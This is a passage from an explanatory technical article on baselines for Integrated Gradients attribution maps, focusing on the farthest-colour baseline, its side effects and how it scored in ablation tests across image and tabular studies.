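Kindermans and colleagues also found a shift that changes the IG maps even with the lowest-value baseline. They added a picture of a checkered box to every image and again adjusted the biases to keep the network's outputs the same. This time the checkered pattern appeared in the IG maps with both baselines. A uniform baseline in the new coding corresponds to a checkered image in the old one, so IG was comparing each digit with a checkered image. They then used a hand-drawn cat to work out a shift that would make a method that multiplies gradients by the input produce a map of their own design for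 one particular digit.

Adding a checkerboard to an image is a deliberate change, but ordinary programs also recode images. For example, the skin lesion network's programmers normalised the photographs with the average colours of ImageNet, so a baseline of zeros would have been a greyish average colour. If someone reports using "a zero baseline" on such a network, readers also need to know the preprocessing to tell which colour IG ignores.

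The experiment supports the claim that the colour bias comes from outside the model. The two networks behave identically on every digit, so differences between their maps can't reflect what they have learned. The experiment gives less support to the view that IG itself is unreliable. The maps changed because the images were recoded and the baseline was not, which changed the comparison without anyone stating it. If the baseline had been recoded too, the maps would have stayed the same.

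Kindermans and colleagues warn that a baseline with an unintended meaning could go unnoticed with sound or text, because there is often nothing to look at. With images, a viewer may at least notice that the attribution map looks odd.

### Reporting the baseline

In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They organise the field around five choices that a method may involve: which reference to use, how to score a model when features are absent, which path to follow, how to perturb the input, and which quantity to preserve when passing credit back through a network. IG's formal guarantees hold only after a user has made the choices that apply to it.

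They therefore object to calling every dependence on the baseline a failure. They would use the word only when researchers don't say which baseline they used, or when researchers present the result as the one true explanation although it depends on a setting. Otherwise they consider the dependence correct behaviour.

This rule is sensible for deciding whether the numbers are right, but a disclosed baseline can still be a poor choice. The same survey describes the zero baseline as "almost always wrong" for images and prefers a blurred or average image. Even when a paper states that it used a black baseline, readers may not be able to tell whether the network relied on a dark object.

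Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They ask researchers to name the baseline, such as black, an average image or a blurred one. Researchers who average over many baselines should say where these came from and how many they used. They should also describe the display, including whether the map shows positive and negative values or only absolute values. For colour images, the Kindermans experiment suggests also reporting how the pixels are coded, so that readers can work out what colour the baseline was.

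People who look at the maps also need to know the baseline. Sundararajan and Taly note that people use the picture and not the underlying numbers, but the picture alone doesn't show the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a score close to zero as a sign that the feature "did not influence" the output, and a viewer might read a dark area of a map the same way. For the killer whale, a caption would have to explain that the map compares the photograph with a black image, so a dark area can mean either that the network didn't use those pixels or that they were already black in the photograph.

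## How is the farthest-colour baseline built, and what does it change?

Integrated Gradients with a single-colour baseline ignores pixels of that colour, so *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* proposes a "maximum distance baseline" that changes with the image. It is the valid image farthest from the input in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two images' channel values. This baseline is white where the photograph is black and black where it is white, so neither colour can match it.

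### Building the baseline

Finding the farthest image doesn't require a search. The L1 distance is

D(x, x') = Σ_i |x_i − x'_i|

and each term depends on one channel of one pixel, so making each term as large as possible also makes the sum as large as possible. If a channel's values run from a to b, the farthest valid value from x_i is always one of these two ends. The procedure has three steps:

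1. Find the lowest and highest valid values, a and b, for each channel.
2. Compare each x_i with the middle of the range, (a + b)/2. Set x'_i to a if x_i is above the middle and to b if it is below.
3. Run ordinary IG with x' as the baseline.

A value exactly in the middle of the range is equally far from both ends, and the definition doesn't specify which end to use as the baseline. This tie can't occur with ordinary 8-bit pixels because their values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the middle is 127.5. A value of 127 gets a baseline of 255, and a value of 128 gets a baseline of 0.

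In a colour image, each channel of a baseline pixel is at either its minimum or its maximum, so the pixel can be only one of eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. The baseline looks like a crude photographic negative. A true negative, which replaces x_i with 1 − x_i, would not work because it leaves mid-grey pixels unchanged, and IG would ignore them.

IG itself needs no modification. Keras' *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients*, a tutorial for the Keras deep-learning library, contains a function that accepts any image as the baseline and uses black if the user supplies none. For 8-bit images, one line of Python builds the farthest-colour baseline:

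`baseline = np.where(image > 127.5, 0, 255)`

The function uses 50 steps by default, which may be too few for the farthest-colour baseline. No other valid baseline is farther from the image, so the same number of steps leaves larger gaps between the points on the path. The completeness check will show whether 50 is enough.

### The range after preprocessing

The valid range has to be the range of values the network receives, and most programs rescale pixels first. On the scale from −1 to 1 that Kavak and Wachinger use, the middle is 0. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, rescaled MNIST digits to run from −0.42 for black to 2.82 for white, so the middle is 1.2.

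Tan's digits are rescaled, so using 0 and 1 as the ends of their range would produce the wrong baseline. For example, a grey of 0.4 becomes about 0.87 after rescaling. That is below the middle of the true range, so its baseline value should be 2.82, which is 1.95 away. If the ends were 0 and 1, the same pixel would count as light and get a baseline of 0, less than half as far away. The worst case is a rescaled value of 0.5, whose baseline would be only 15 percent of the true range away.

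Colour networks often have a different input range for each channel. The usual ImageNet preprocessing subtracts each channel's average and divides by its standard deviation, so red runs from about −2.12 to 2.25 and blue from about −1.80 to 2.64. The easiest way to avoid mistakes is to build the baseline from the original pixels, then preprocess it and the input image the same way. This works because shifting and stretching a channel doesn't change which end of its range is farther from a given pixel.

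The farthest-colour baseline also passes the simpler of the two recoding tests by Kindermans and colleagues. Subtracting 1 from every pixel shifts both ends of the pixel range by the same amount, so the baseline shifts with the image.

### Other measures of distance

The choice of L1 distance hardly matters. Euclidean distance also moves each channel to its farther end, because a larger difference has a larger square. Weighting the channels unequally doesn't change the result either, as long as every weight is positive. For the pixel (0.1, 0.49, 0.9), all these distances give the colour (1, 1, 0), which is yellow.

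The maximum norm is an exception because it counts only the largest channel difference. For the same pixel, yellow and the colour (1, 0.49, 0.9) are both 0.9 away. But that colour's green and blue values match the pixel's, so using it as the baseline would give both channels no credit.

Using a distance based on human vision can also change which colour is farthest. In CIELAB, a colour space whose distances roughly follow perceived differences, a very dark grey of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is farther from pure blue than from white. With a pure blue baseline, the pixel's red and green difference factors would be only 0.1, so Integrated Gradients would be almost as insensitive to those channels as with a black baseline.

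Tan's paper describes the baseline as the point "farthest apart in chromaticity space" and elsewhere refers to "colorimetric distance". Chromaticity is colour without brightness, so light grey and dark grey have the same chromaticity. Taken literally, the description gives no way to choose between a dark and a light baseline for a grey pixel. But Tan used the baseline on MNIST, where every pixel is a shade of grey, and reports that it reveals object boundaries and grey values. A rule based on chromaticity could not produce that result, so Tan probably used the ordinary per-channel rule, which takes brightness into account, and described it loosely.

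### The farthest observation

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) and *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) use the name "maximum distance baseline" for something else. Both papers deal with tabular data, and their baseline is the existing row of the dataset, such as one credit-card customer's record, that is farthest away in L1 distance.

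A practical reason for the change is that pixels have a lowest and a highest value, but many other quantities do not. In one experiment, Izzo and colleagues drew five features from a normal distribution, which has no limits in either direction and so no farthest valid point. They present the baseline as a remedy for the same problem as in images. With a baseline of zeros, a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 never gets any credit.

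However, the farthest row can still match the input in some features. Suppose a person has the values (1, 0, 0) for three yes-or-no features, and the only other rows in the data are (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The row (1, 1, 1) differs from the person in two features and (0, 0, 0) in only one, so (1, 1, 1) becomes the baseline. The first feature is 1 in both the person and the baseline, so it gets no credit from IG or from the Shapley values that Izzo and colleagues used. Choosing the farthest value separately for each feature would give (0, 1, 1), which differs from the person in every feature, but nobody in the data has that combination, and it might be impossible.

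Haug and colleagues warn that the farthest observation may be an outlier. In a single column with the values 1, 2, 3 and 100, for example, 100 is the baseline for each of the other three, so deleting its row would change all three explanations. The farthest-colour baseline for a photograph doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the photograph and the valid range of pixel values.

L1 distance also causes a problem for non-numeric categories. Haug and colleagues coded them as whole numbers, which makes category 3 three times as far from category 0 as category 1 is, even if the numbering is arbitrary.

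The farthest observation and the farthest colour are therefore different baselines, and a poor test score for one is only weak evidence against the other.

### The four-pixel strip

In the four-pixel strip, the first two pixels are darker than mid-grey and the last two are lighter, so the baseline is white, white, black, black. Because the model adds up the pixels, each attribution again equals the difference factor.

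| | Pixel 0.1 | Pixel 0.49 | Pixel 0.51 | Pixel 0.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Attribution | −0.9 | −0.51 | 0.51 | 0.9 | 0 |

With the farthest-colour baseline, no pixel has a difference factor of zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, the size of the factor is the larger of x_i and 1 − x_i, so it is always between 0.5 and 1. If two pixels have the same average gradient, one can get at most twice as much credit as the other. In the strip, the ratio is about 1.8 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for a black baseline and 40 to 1 for a mid-grey one.

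Some bias remains, since black and white pixels still get up to twice as much credit as mid-grey ones. No valid baseline could give mid-grey a larger difference factor, because mid-grey is only 0.5 from either end of the range.

The strip and its baseline both score 2, so the attributions sum to 0 and are no longer shares of the strip's output. The farthest-colour rule doesn't use the model's score, so it can't guarantee the near-zero baseline score that Sundararajan and colleagues ask for.

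### What the baseline repairs

The model that detects a dark pixel next to a bright one shows the benefit more clearly. Its output is (1 − x₁) × x₂, and the input is a black pixel followed by a white one, (0, 1). The black and white baselines each gave all the credit to one pixel.

The farthest-colour baseline is (1, 0), which scores 0. At position α on the path, the two pixels have the values 1 − α and α. The gradient for the first pixel is −x₂ = −α, which averages −0.5, and its difference factor is −1, so its attribution is 0.5. The gradient for the second pixel is 1 − x₁ = α, which averages 0.5, and its difference factor is 1, so each pixel gets half of the output of 1.

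If a network recognises a killer whale by the contrast between its black skin and white patches, both can now get credit. So can the brown lesion and the pale skin from the earlier example. The lesion's colour, (0.4, 0.25, 0.2), gets a white baseline, and the skin's colour, (0.9, 0.7, 0.6), gets a black one. With a gradient of 1 in every channel, the lesion pixel gets −2.15 in total and the skin pixel gets 2.2, so they are almost equally bright in a map of absolute values. With a black baseline for both, the lesion pixel would get only 0.85, while the skin pixel would still get 2.2.

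However, the baseline guarantees only a large difference factor. In the earlier model that responds only to mid-grey, a white pixel still gets no attribution, because its baseline is still black.

### Opposite signs for nearly equal pixels

The farthest-colour baseline also has two side effects that follow from the formula, though the article that proposed it doesn't discuss them. The first appears in the middle of the strip, where the pixels 0.49 and 0.51 look almost identical but get attributions of −0.51 and 0.51. With a black baseline, they got 0.49 and 0.51.

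Both numbers are correct. The darker pixel lowers the total compared with a white pixel, and the lighter one raises it compared with a black pixel. But a reader who sees opposite signs will probably assume that the model treats the two pixels differently, when only the baseline colour differs.

The brightness of a plain wall in a photograph might drift from 127 to 128. Nobody would see the change, but the baseline would jump from white to black. The example *integrated gradients imagenet*, from the machine-learning software company Seldon, colours negative attributions red and positive ones green. If the network responded to the whole wall in the same way, one part would be red and the other green.

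Showing only absolute values hides the jump in a linear model, but not in general. The darkness detector, whose output is max(0, 0.5 − x), gives these results:

| Pixel | Output | Baseline value | Output on baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The baseline fixes the original problem, since the black pixel now gets the full 0.5. But a pixel at 0.51, to which the detector doesn't respond, gets -0.5. In a map of absolute values, it would be as bright as the black pixel and fifty times as bright as the pixel at 0.49.

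In an additive model, the size of this jump depends only on g, the function the model applies to the pixel. The attribution is g(x) − g(1) just below the middle and g(x) − g(0) just above it, so it jumps by g(1) − g(0), the difference between the model's responses to white and to black. Changing the path doesn't change the jump, because attributions in an additive model don't depend on the path.

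The jump could also make maps less stable. Imperceptible changes to an image can already alter an IG map drastically while the prediction stays the same. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, attribute this to irregular gradients and propose a method to address it. With the farthest-colour baseline, the starting point of the path can change as well. If a little noise moves many pixels across the middle of the colour range, IG compares almost the same photograph with a very different baseline. They tested their method with twelve baselines but not this one, so their results don't show how large the effect is in practice.

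### Channels that cancel

The second side effect concerns colour and appears when a map shows the sum of a pixel's three channel attributions, as in Seldon's example and several measurements by Myana and colleagues.

Consider an olive pixel with the values (0.5, 0.5, 0) in a model that adds up all three channels with equal weights. Suppose the tie in the red and green channels goes to 0. The baseline is then (0, 0, 1), pure blue, and the difference factors are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The sum is

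0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0

so the olive pixel is black on the map, just as if it had matched the baseline. With a black baseline it would have got 1. Sending the tie to 1 instead would make the baseline white and the sum −0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −2.

This also happens without an exact tie. On the 8-bit scale, the olive colour (128, 128, 0) has a blue baseline and gets about 0.004, while (127, 127, 0) has a white baseline and gets about −2.004. A viewer could not tell the two colours apart, but the first is nearly invisible on the map and the second is bright.

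In the same model, if all three channels are on the same side of the middle, their difference factors have the same sign, and the sum has a size between 1.5 and 3. If one channel is on the opposite side from the other two, the factors partly cancel, and the sum has a size between 0 and 1.5. Black and white pixels get 3, while pure red gets only 1, since its difference factors are 1, −1 and −1. The two-to-one limit therefore applies to single channels but not to pixels in the finished map, where strong colours can be much dimmer than greys.

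Channels can cancel with a black baseline too, but only if their average gradients have different signs, because no difference factor is negative. With the farthest-colour baseline, they can cancel even when the model responds to all three channels in the same way. This baseline can also increase a pixel's total attribution. If the model's output is red plus green minus blue, the olive pixel gets 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, twice as much as with a black baseline.

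Taking absolute values before adding the channels, as the TensorFlow tutorial does, prevents the cancellation. In the model with equal weights, the olive pixel then gets 2 and every pixel gets between 1.5 and 3, so again no pixel gets more than twice as much as another. The map loses the signs, but with this baseline those signs depend partly on which side of the middle the pixel is on.

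## What is wrong with a baseline that is the opposite of the image?

The farthest-colour baseline keeps Integrated Gradients from ignoring a colour, but it isn't neutral. A baseline should represent the absence of whatever the photograph shows. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which proposed the farthest-colour baseline, concedes that it "doesn't really represent missingness" because it contains a lot of information about the photograph. Tan agrees, and notes that object outlines remain visible in it.

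### How much of the image remains

In an 8-bit image, each channel value is an eight-digit binary number whose first digit is 1 for values of 128 or more. The baseline is 0 exactly where that digit is 1, so it preserves the first digit of every value and loses the other seven. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the baseline therefore preserves 150,528 binary digits from the image, while a black baseline preserves none.

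An object's outline survives in the baseline wherever the object and its surroundings are on opposite sides of the middle of the range in at least one channel. A black whale against a pale sky becomes a white whale against a black sky. The same whale in dark water disappears, because both get a white baseline. The baseline can also create an outline, such as the jump from white to black between the two middle pixels of the four-pixel strip.

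Neural networks can often classify negatives correctly, though less reliably than people. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on ordinary images and tested them on negatives in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017). On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best network's accuracy fell from 84 to 48 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On German traffic signs it fell from 98.5 to 12.7 percent, while the accuracy of ten people on the same task fell by only about one point.

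Colour inversion affects newer models less. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on a benchmark where they normally score between 85 and 91 percent. Inverting the colours lowered their scores by 10.1 points on average, and removing the images lowered them by 46.7. With inverted images, the models therefore kept almost four-fifths of the benefit they got from the originals. Both studies used negatives that keep all their shades. The farthest-colour baseline has only two levels per channel, so it may be harder for networks to recognise.

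### When the baseline scores as high as the image

If a network scores a photograph 0.95 and its opposite 0.40, completeness means that the attributions in the map add up to only the difference, 0.55. Evidence that both images contain, such as the shape of the object, may then get little credit. On the four-pixel strip, the two scores are equal, so the attributions add up to zero.

A model that detects an edge between two pixels, whichever of them is darker, shows what can go missing:

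f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)²

For a black pixel next to a white one, (0, 1), the detector gives its maximum output, 1. The opposite baseline, (1, 0), also scores 1. Along the path, the first pixel has the value 1 − α and the second has the value α, so the gradient for the first is 2(1 − 2α), which falls steadily from 2 to −2 and averages 0. The gradient for the second pixel is the same with the opposite sign. Both pixels therefore get an attribution of 0, and the map is blank even though the detector gives its maximum output for the image. A black baseline would at least give the white pixel an attribution of 1.

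With a softer edge, both pixels get negative attributions. For the pixels (0.1, 0.9), the output is 0.64, but the baseline is still (1, 0), where the output is 1. Each pixel gets −0.18, as if it were evidence against an edge.

In the previous section, this baseline worked well for a black pixel next to a white one because that model responded only when the first pixel was dark. The baseline suits features that depend on which side is darker, but it can hide others.

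*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, distinguishes two senses in which a baseline can represent absence. In the basic sense, the model's score for the class is about zero on the baseline. In the semantic sense, the baseline is also a plausible image that closely resembles the input but lacks any evidence for the class, such as the same patient's scan without the disease. The farthest-colour baseline guarantees neither. It could even introduce signs of disease, because pneumonia looks pale on a chest X-ray and the baseline would turn dark, healthy lungs white.

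### Contrast reverses on the way

IG also depends on the images between the baseline and the photograph. With a black baseline, these are darker versions of the photograph, and its light parts stay lighter than its dark parts throughout. With the farthest-colour baseline, the path begins with something close to a negative, and the contrast has to reverse before the end. In the four-pixel strip, the values change as follows:

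| Position α | Pixel 0.1 | Pixel 0.49 | Pixel 0.51 | Pixel 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 5/9 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 1 (strip) | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.9 |

The outer pixels have the values 1 − 0.9α and 0.9α, which both equal 0.5 when α is 5/9. Before that point, the pixel that is darker in the original strip is the lighter of the two. The middle pixels don't switch order until α is about 0.98. When α is 0.8, the strip gets lighter, then darker, then lighter again, a pattern that appears in neither the original strip nor its baseline.

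In general, a dark pixel d and a light pixel l on opposite sides of the middle have the same value at

α = 1 / (1 + l − d)

Since l − d is between 0 and 1, this point is always at least halfway along the path, so the contrast between every such pair is reversed for at least half of it. Two pixels on the same side of the middle start from the same baseline value and keep their correct order. A whale's outline can therefore be reversed while the shading on its skin is correct, which doesn't happen in a photograph or a negative.

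The gradient at each point describes how the network responds to small changes in that intermediate image. If the network misclassifies the intermediate image, the gradient may reveal little about how it classifies the original. When Hosseini and colleagues tested a digit network on negatives, it was right only 35 percent of the time and predicted 4 and 6 too often. Suppose such a network classifies the negative of a 7 as a 4. The gradient for the "7" output then shows which changes to the negative would increase that output, and these may not involve the strokes the network uses to recognise an ordinary 7.

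No baseline avoids this problem entirely. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that interpolated images generally lie outside the training data, and a photograph at 10 percent brightness is unusual too. But dimming seems to disturb models much less than inversion does. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, even the strongest darkening caused a drop of only 1.6 points, compared with 10.1 for inverted colours.

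Which of the two objections matters more also depends on whether the network recognises negatives. If it does, the baseline's score may be far from zero. If it doesn't, the score may be close to zero, as IG's inventors ask, but much of the path consists of images that the network misreads.

### Longer paths need more steps

The farthest-colour baseline also makes the path as long as it can be. This affects the accuracy of the sum that replaces the integral. Choi and colleagues give an upper limit for the error in feature i's attribution:

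error_i ≤ M × ‖x − x'‖² / (2B)

Here B is the number of steps and ‖x − x'‖ is the Euclidean distance between the image and the baseline. M is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes per unit of distance along the path. (The paper defines M per unit of α, which would count some of the distance twice.)

The distance is squared because it affects the error in two ways. A longer path with the same number of steps has wider gaps between its points, so the gradient can change more from one point to the next. The difference factor, which cannot exceed the distance, then multiplies this error.

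The farthest-colour baseline makes this squared term as large as possible. For the four-pixel strip the term is 2.14, compared with 1.32 for a black baseline. If M is the same for both paths, the farthest-colour baseline needs about 62 percent more steps for the same guarantee. For an image whose values are spread evenly over the range, it needs 75 percent more. The difference is much larger for very dark images. If every value is 0.1, the squared distance from white is 81 times the squared distance from black.

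The formula gives only a worst case, and it assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, whereas in a ReLU network it changes in jumps. The problem is also modest in practice, since users can usually tell from the completeness check when they need more steps.

### Behaviour far from the image

More steps make the integral more accurate, but they don't change what it measures. If a model's input is a single pixel, completeness requires the pixel's attribution to be f(x) − f(x'), whatever the model does in between. For example, if the pixel is 0.1, the baseline is white, and the model outputs 0.4 on the pixel and 0 on white, the attribution is 0.4 whether a slightly lighter pixel would raise or lower the output.

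With several pixels, the model's behaviour far from the input can also determine how Integrated Gradients divides credit among them. In the two-pixel simulation by Kapishnikov and colleagues, random values far from the input sometimes left one of two equally important pixels with no credit. The researchers call this problematic and write that they "expect some degree of locality". They add that different starting weights or learning rates could cause such differences between real networks. Two networks that respond identically to whale photographs could then produce different maps because they respond differently to inverted whales.

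However, the problem in the simulation affects any baseline about as far from the pixels as the farthest colour. Both pixels have the value 127, so their farthest colour is white, 128 levels away, and black is almost as far, at 127 levels.

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove a broader result, that no saliency map can in general satisfy both completeness and a property they call weak dependence. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, which means that it divides the space of images into regions and applies one linear function in each. Weak dependence, which they want a saliency map to have, means that the map depends only on the function that applies to the image. A linear function of D pixels has D weights and a constant, and a map with D numbers can't record all D + 1.

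Their example has two features. The output is x₁ + 3x₂ if both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ if both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives these attributions:

| Input | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The same function, 3x₁ + x₂, applies to all three inputs, so the first feature always has three times the weight of the second. Yet IG ranks the first feature below the second for the first input, equal to it for the next, and above it for the last. Two-thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the other region, where the second feature has the larger weight, but only a quarter of the path to (4, 4) does.

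In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues study methods that, like IG, satisfy completeness and treat additive models one feature at a time. They prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, a user of such a method may do no better than guessing at simple questions about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether raising a feature raises the output. Two models can behave in opposite ways near the input and still get the same attribution, because they also differ between the input and the baseline. For such questions, they recommend changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary.

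This theorem only requires the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood, not to be far away, and a black baseline is also well outside the neighbourhood of most pixels. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt IG as a guide to local behaviour, but it gives little reason to prefer black to the farthest colour.

### The case for a nearby baseline

An obvious response is to move the baseline closer to the image. Morasso and colleagues recommend the nearest point at which the network is undecided between two classes, provided it lies within the range of the data. A path from farther away can cross the boundary between the classes several times, and in their two-feature example the gradient peaks at each crossing. The attributions then partly reflect the network's behaviour at the extra crossings, which has little to do with the input. Morasso and colleagues call such attributions meaningless,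 but that seems too strong, since the attributions still add up to the change in output and the experiments used only synthetic data.

Choi and colleagues also want the baseline to be close to the image. They fit their baseline to the model and keep it within a Euclidean distance of 0.25 from the image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the farthest-colour baseline for a 224 by 224 colour image is at least 194 away.

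In *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) prove that IG satisfies completeness and weak dependence if the baseline and the input lie in the same linear region. In the example above, a baseline of (3, 3) gives the input (4, 4) attributions of 3 and 1, which match the weights.

But this brings back saturation. The gradient is constant within a linear region, so IG reduces to the gradient at the input multiplied by the difference factor. In the first section's example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), an input of 2 would get no credit with a baseline of 1.5, because the function is flat between them. A baseline has to be far enough from the input to leave the flat part, but the opposite of the image is much farther away than necessary.

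Akhtar and Jalwana propose a compromise that also prevents baseline blindness. Their baseline must differ from the image by at least a fixed amount in every feature, but the model must give nearly the same output for both. On 2,500 ImageNet photographs and the ResNet-50 network, their method scored 0.53 in a test that inserts and deletes the highest-ranked pixels, compared with 0.37 for ordinary IG. Most of the gain came from the baseline, since the same method scored only 0.38 with IG's usual one. This weakens the objection about completeness, because the model's output for their baseline is almost as high as for the image. Such a high output prevents users from reading attributions as shares of the prediction, but it need not make the ranking of the pixels worse.

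### What the opposite image is good for

The farthest-colour baseline gives every channel a large difference factor. It is also always the same for a given image, whereas maps from random baselines change with every run, as Kapishnikov and colleagues point out. It requires no search for a suitable image and no training data, which a hospital might be unable to share.

With the opposite image as its baseline, Integrated Gradients addresses why the network scores an image higher or lower than its opposite. This question is unusual but well defined, and it can be the right one if the direction of contrast matters. For example, a developer may want to know whether a melanoma classifier depends on a lesion being darker than the skin around it. The baseline is much less suitable for finding out whether the classifier relies on the lesion's outline, because the opposite image usually has the same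 outline.

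## How has the farthest-colour baseline scored, and can the tests be trusted?

No study has reported the farthest-colour baseline as the best choice, and in some tests it scored well below a plain black baseline. Most of the evidence comes from four studies, two on images and two on tabular data. In the tabular studies, the baseline of the same name is the existing row farthest from the input.

### How an ablation test works

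All four studies rely on ablation tests, which replace the features a method ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes.

In the four-pixel strip example, the model adds up the pixels 0.1, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.9 to give 2. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients (IG) ranks the lightest pixel first and the darkest last. If the test turns the pixels black one at a time in that order, the output falls to 1.1, 0.59, 0.1 and finally 0. In the opposite order, it falls to 1.9, 1.41, 0.9 and 0. Researchers usually summarise the curve of these outputs by the area under it, called the deletion score. A lower score is better because it means the output drops sooner. Adding up the four outputs gives 1.79 for the first order and 4.21 for the second.

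An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a faster rise is better.

As Myana and colleagues point out, these tests use only the order of the pixels, not the size of their attributions. In the strip, the black, white, mid-grey and farthest-colour baselines produce very different attributions, but all four rank the pixels from lightest to darkest, so they get the same score. If the test ranks pixels by the absolute value of their attributions instead, the order for the white baseline reverses and its score worsens from 1.79 to 4.21. With the farthest-colour baseline, pixels 0.1 and 0.9 then tie for first place.

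### Photographs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports the first ablation tests of the farthest-colour baseline. The researchers took 1,000 photographs that the Inception V4 network classified correctly and ranked each photograph's pixels using every baseline in the article. They then replaced the top pixels with either an average value or the matching pixels from a heavily blurred copy, and tracked the logit of the correct class as a fraction of its original value. A random ranking served as the control.

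A single missing pixel matters little when its colour can be inferred from its neighbours. The researchers therefore added a second kind of test, which replaces a box of pixels around the saliency map's centre of mass.

In the pixel-by-pixel tests, the baseline that averages over training images and the one that uses uniformly random colours did better than most of the others. A blurred baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels by blurring them. In the box tests, every baseline scored about the same and only slightly better than random. The researchers suspect this is because the object usually sits in the middle of a photograph, where the centre of mass of a random map also lies.

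The article plots a curve for the farthest-colour baseline, but its discussion gives no number for it and doesn't list it among the baselines that did well. The researchers decline to name an overall winner. They chose the amount of blur somewhat arbitrarily, and giving each method 500 samples may not have been fair. The farthest-colour baseline can use all 500 on a single path, while an average over training images spreads them over many paths and converges more slowly.

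### Digits and small photographs

Tan published scores for the farthest-colour baseline on three networks. Two classify MNIST digits, a fully connected network with 98.2 percent accuracy and a convolutional network with 98.5 percent. The third, a ResNet18, classifies the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 with 95.6 percent accuracy. Tan used all 10,000 MNIST test images but only 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

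Tan's test measures uncertainty, as the entropy of the network's output, instead of the score for one class. Entropy is 0 when the network gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when it gives every class the same probability. The test replaces pixels with values from an input that maximizes the entropy. A higher score is better because it means that replacing the pixels made the network less certain.

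| IG baseline | Fully connected, MNIST | Convolutional, MNIST | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking (control) | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Black | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.381 |
| White | 0.188 | 0.446 | 0.396 |
| Farthest colour | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| Blurred | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |

On MNIST, the farthest-colour baseline beat the random ranking but had the lowest average of all the baselines. Its lead over random was 46 percent of the zero baseline's lead on the fully connected network and 60 percent on the convolutional one. A second set of results for the convolutional network has lower scores throughout: 0.200 for the farthest colour, 0.379 for zero and 0.054 for random. In that set, the farthest colour's lead was 45 percent of zero's. The size of the deficit is therefore uncertain, but chance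 can't explain it, because the tests used 10,000 images.

On ResNet18, the farthest-colour baseline's deficit against the zero baseline shrinks to 0.004. The standard error of this difference, estimated from the variance of the scores and the number of photographs, is about 0.013 if the two sets of scores are independent, so the difference is too small to show which baseline scores better. Tan writes that the farthest-colour baseline "consistently performs worse" than the other baselines that vary from pixel to pixel, but on this network its average score equals that of the blurred baseline.

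The images changed along with the network, so these results can't show whether the baseline works better on larger networks. CIFAR-10 photographs have no black background covering most of the picture. The test also distinguished less between rankings on ResNet18, where even random pixels scored 0.322. It could still detect some differences, since Gaussian noise beat the farthest colour by 0.072, more than five standard errors.

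MNIST is close to the worst case for a farthest-colour baseline, which turns the blank background of each digit white. An all-white baseline has the same background but scored higher on both MNIST networks, so the background alone doesn't explain the low scores. Unlike the all-white baseline, the farthest-colour baseline also turns the strokes black, which makes it a negative of the digit.

Tan attributes the low scores to this and concludes that explanations become less credible as the baseline contains more information about the image. But a blurred baseline also contains a lot of information about the image, and it scored about the same as the zero baseline on the fully connected network. The reversal of contrast may do more harm than the information, though Tan's experiment can't separate the two effects.

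The entropy measure can also miss important pixels. If replacing a few pixels changes a confident prediction of 7 to an equally confident prediction of 1, those pixels were clearly important, but the entropy hardly changes, so the test shows almost no effect.

### Tables of data

Haug and colleagues tested the farthest observation as a baseline on five datasets. These covered body movements recorded by a phone-like sensor, credit-card fraud, crime in American communities, spam email, and COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They combined each baseline with IG and three other attribution methods, replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise, and measured the drop in the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

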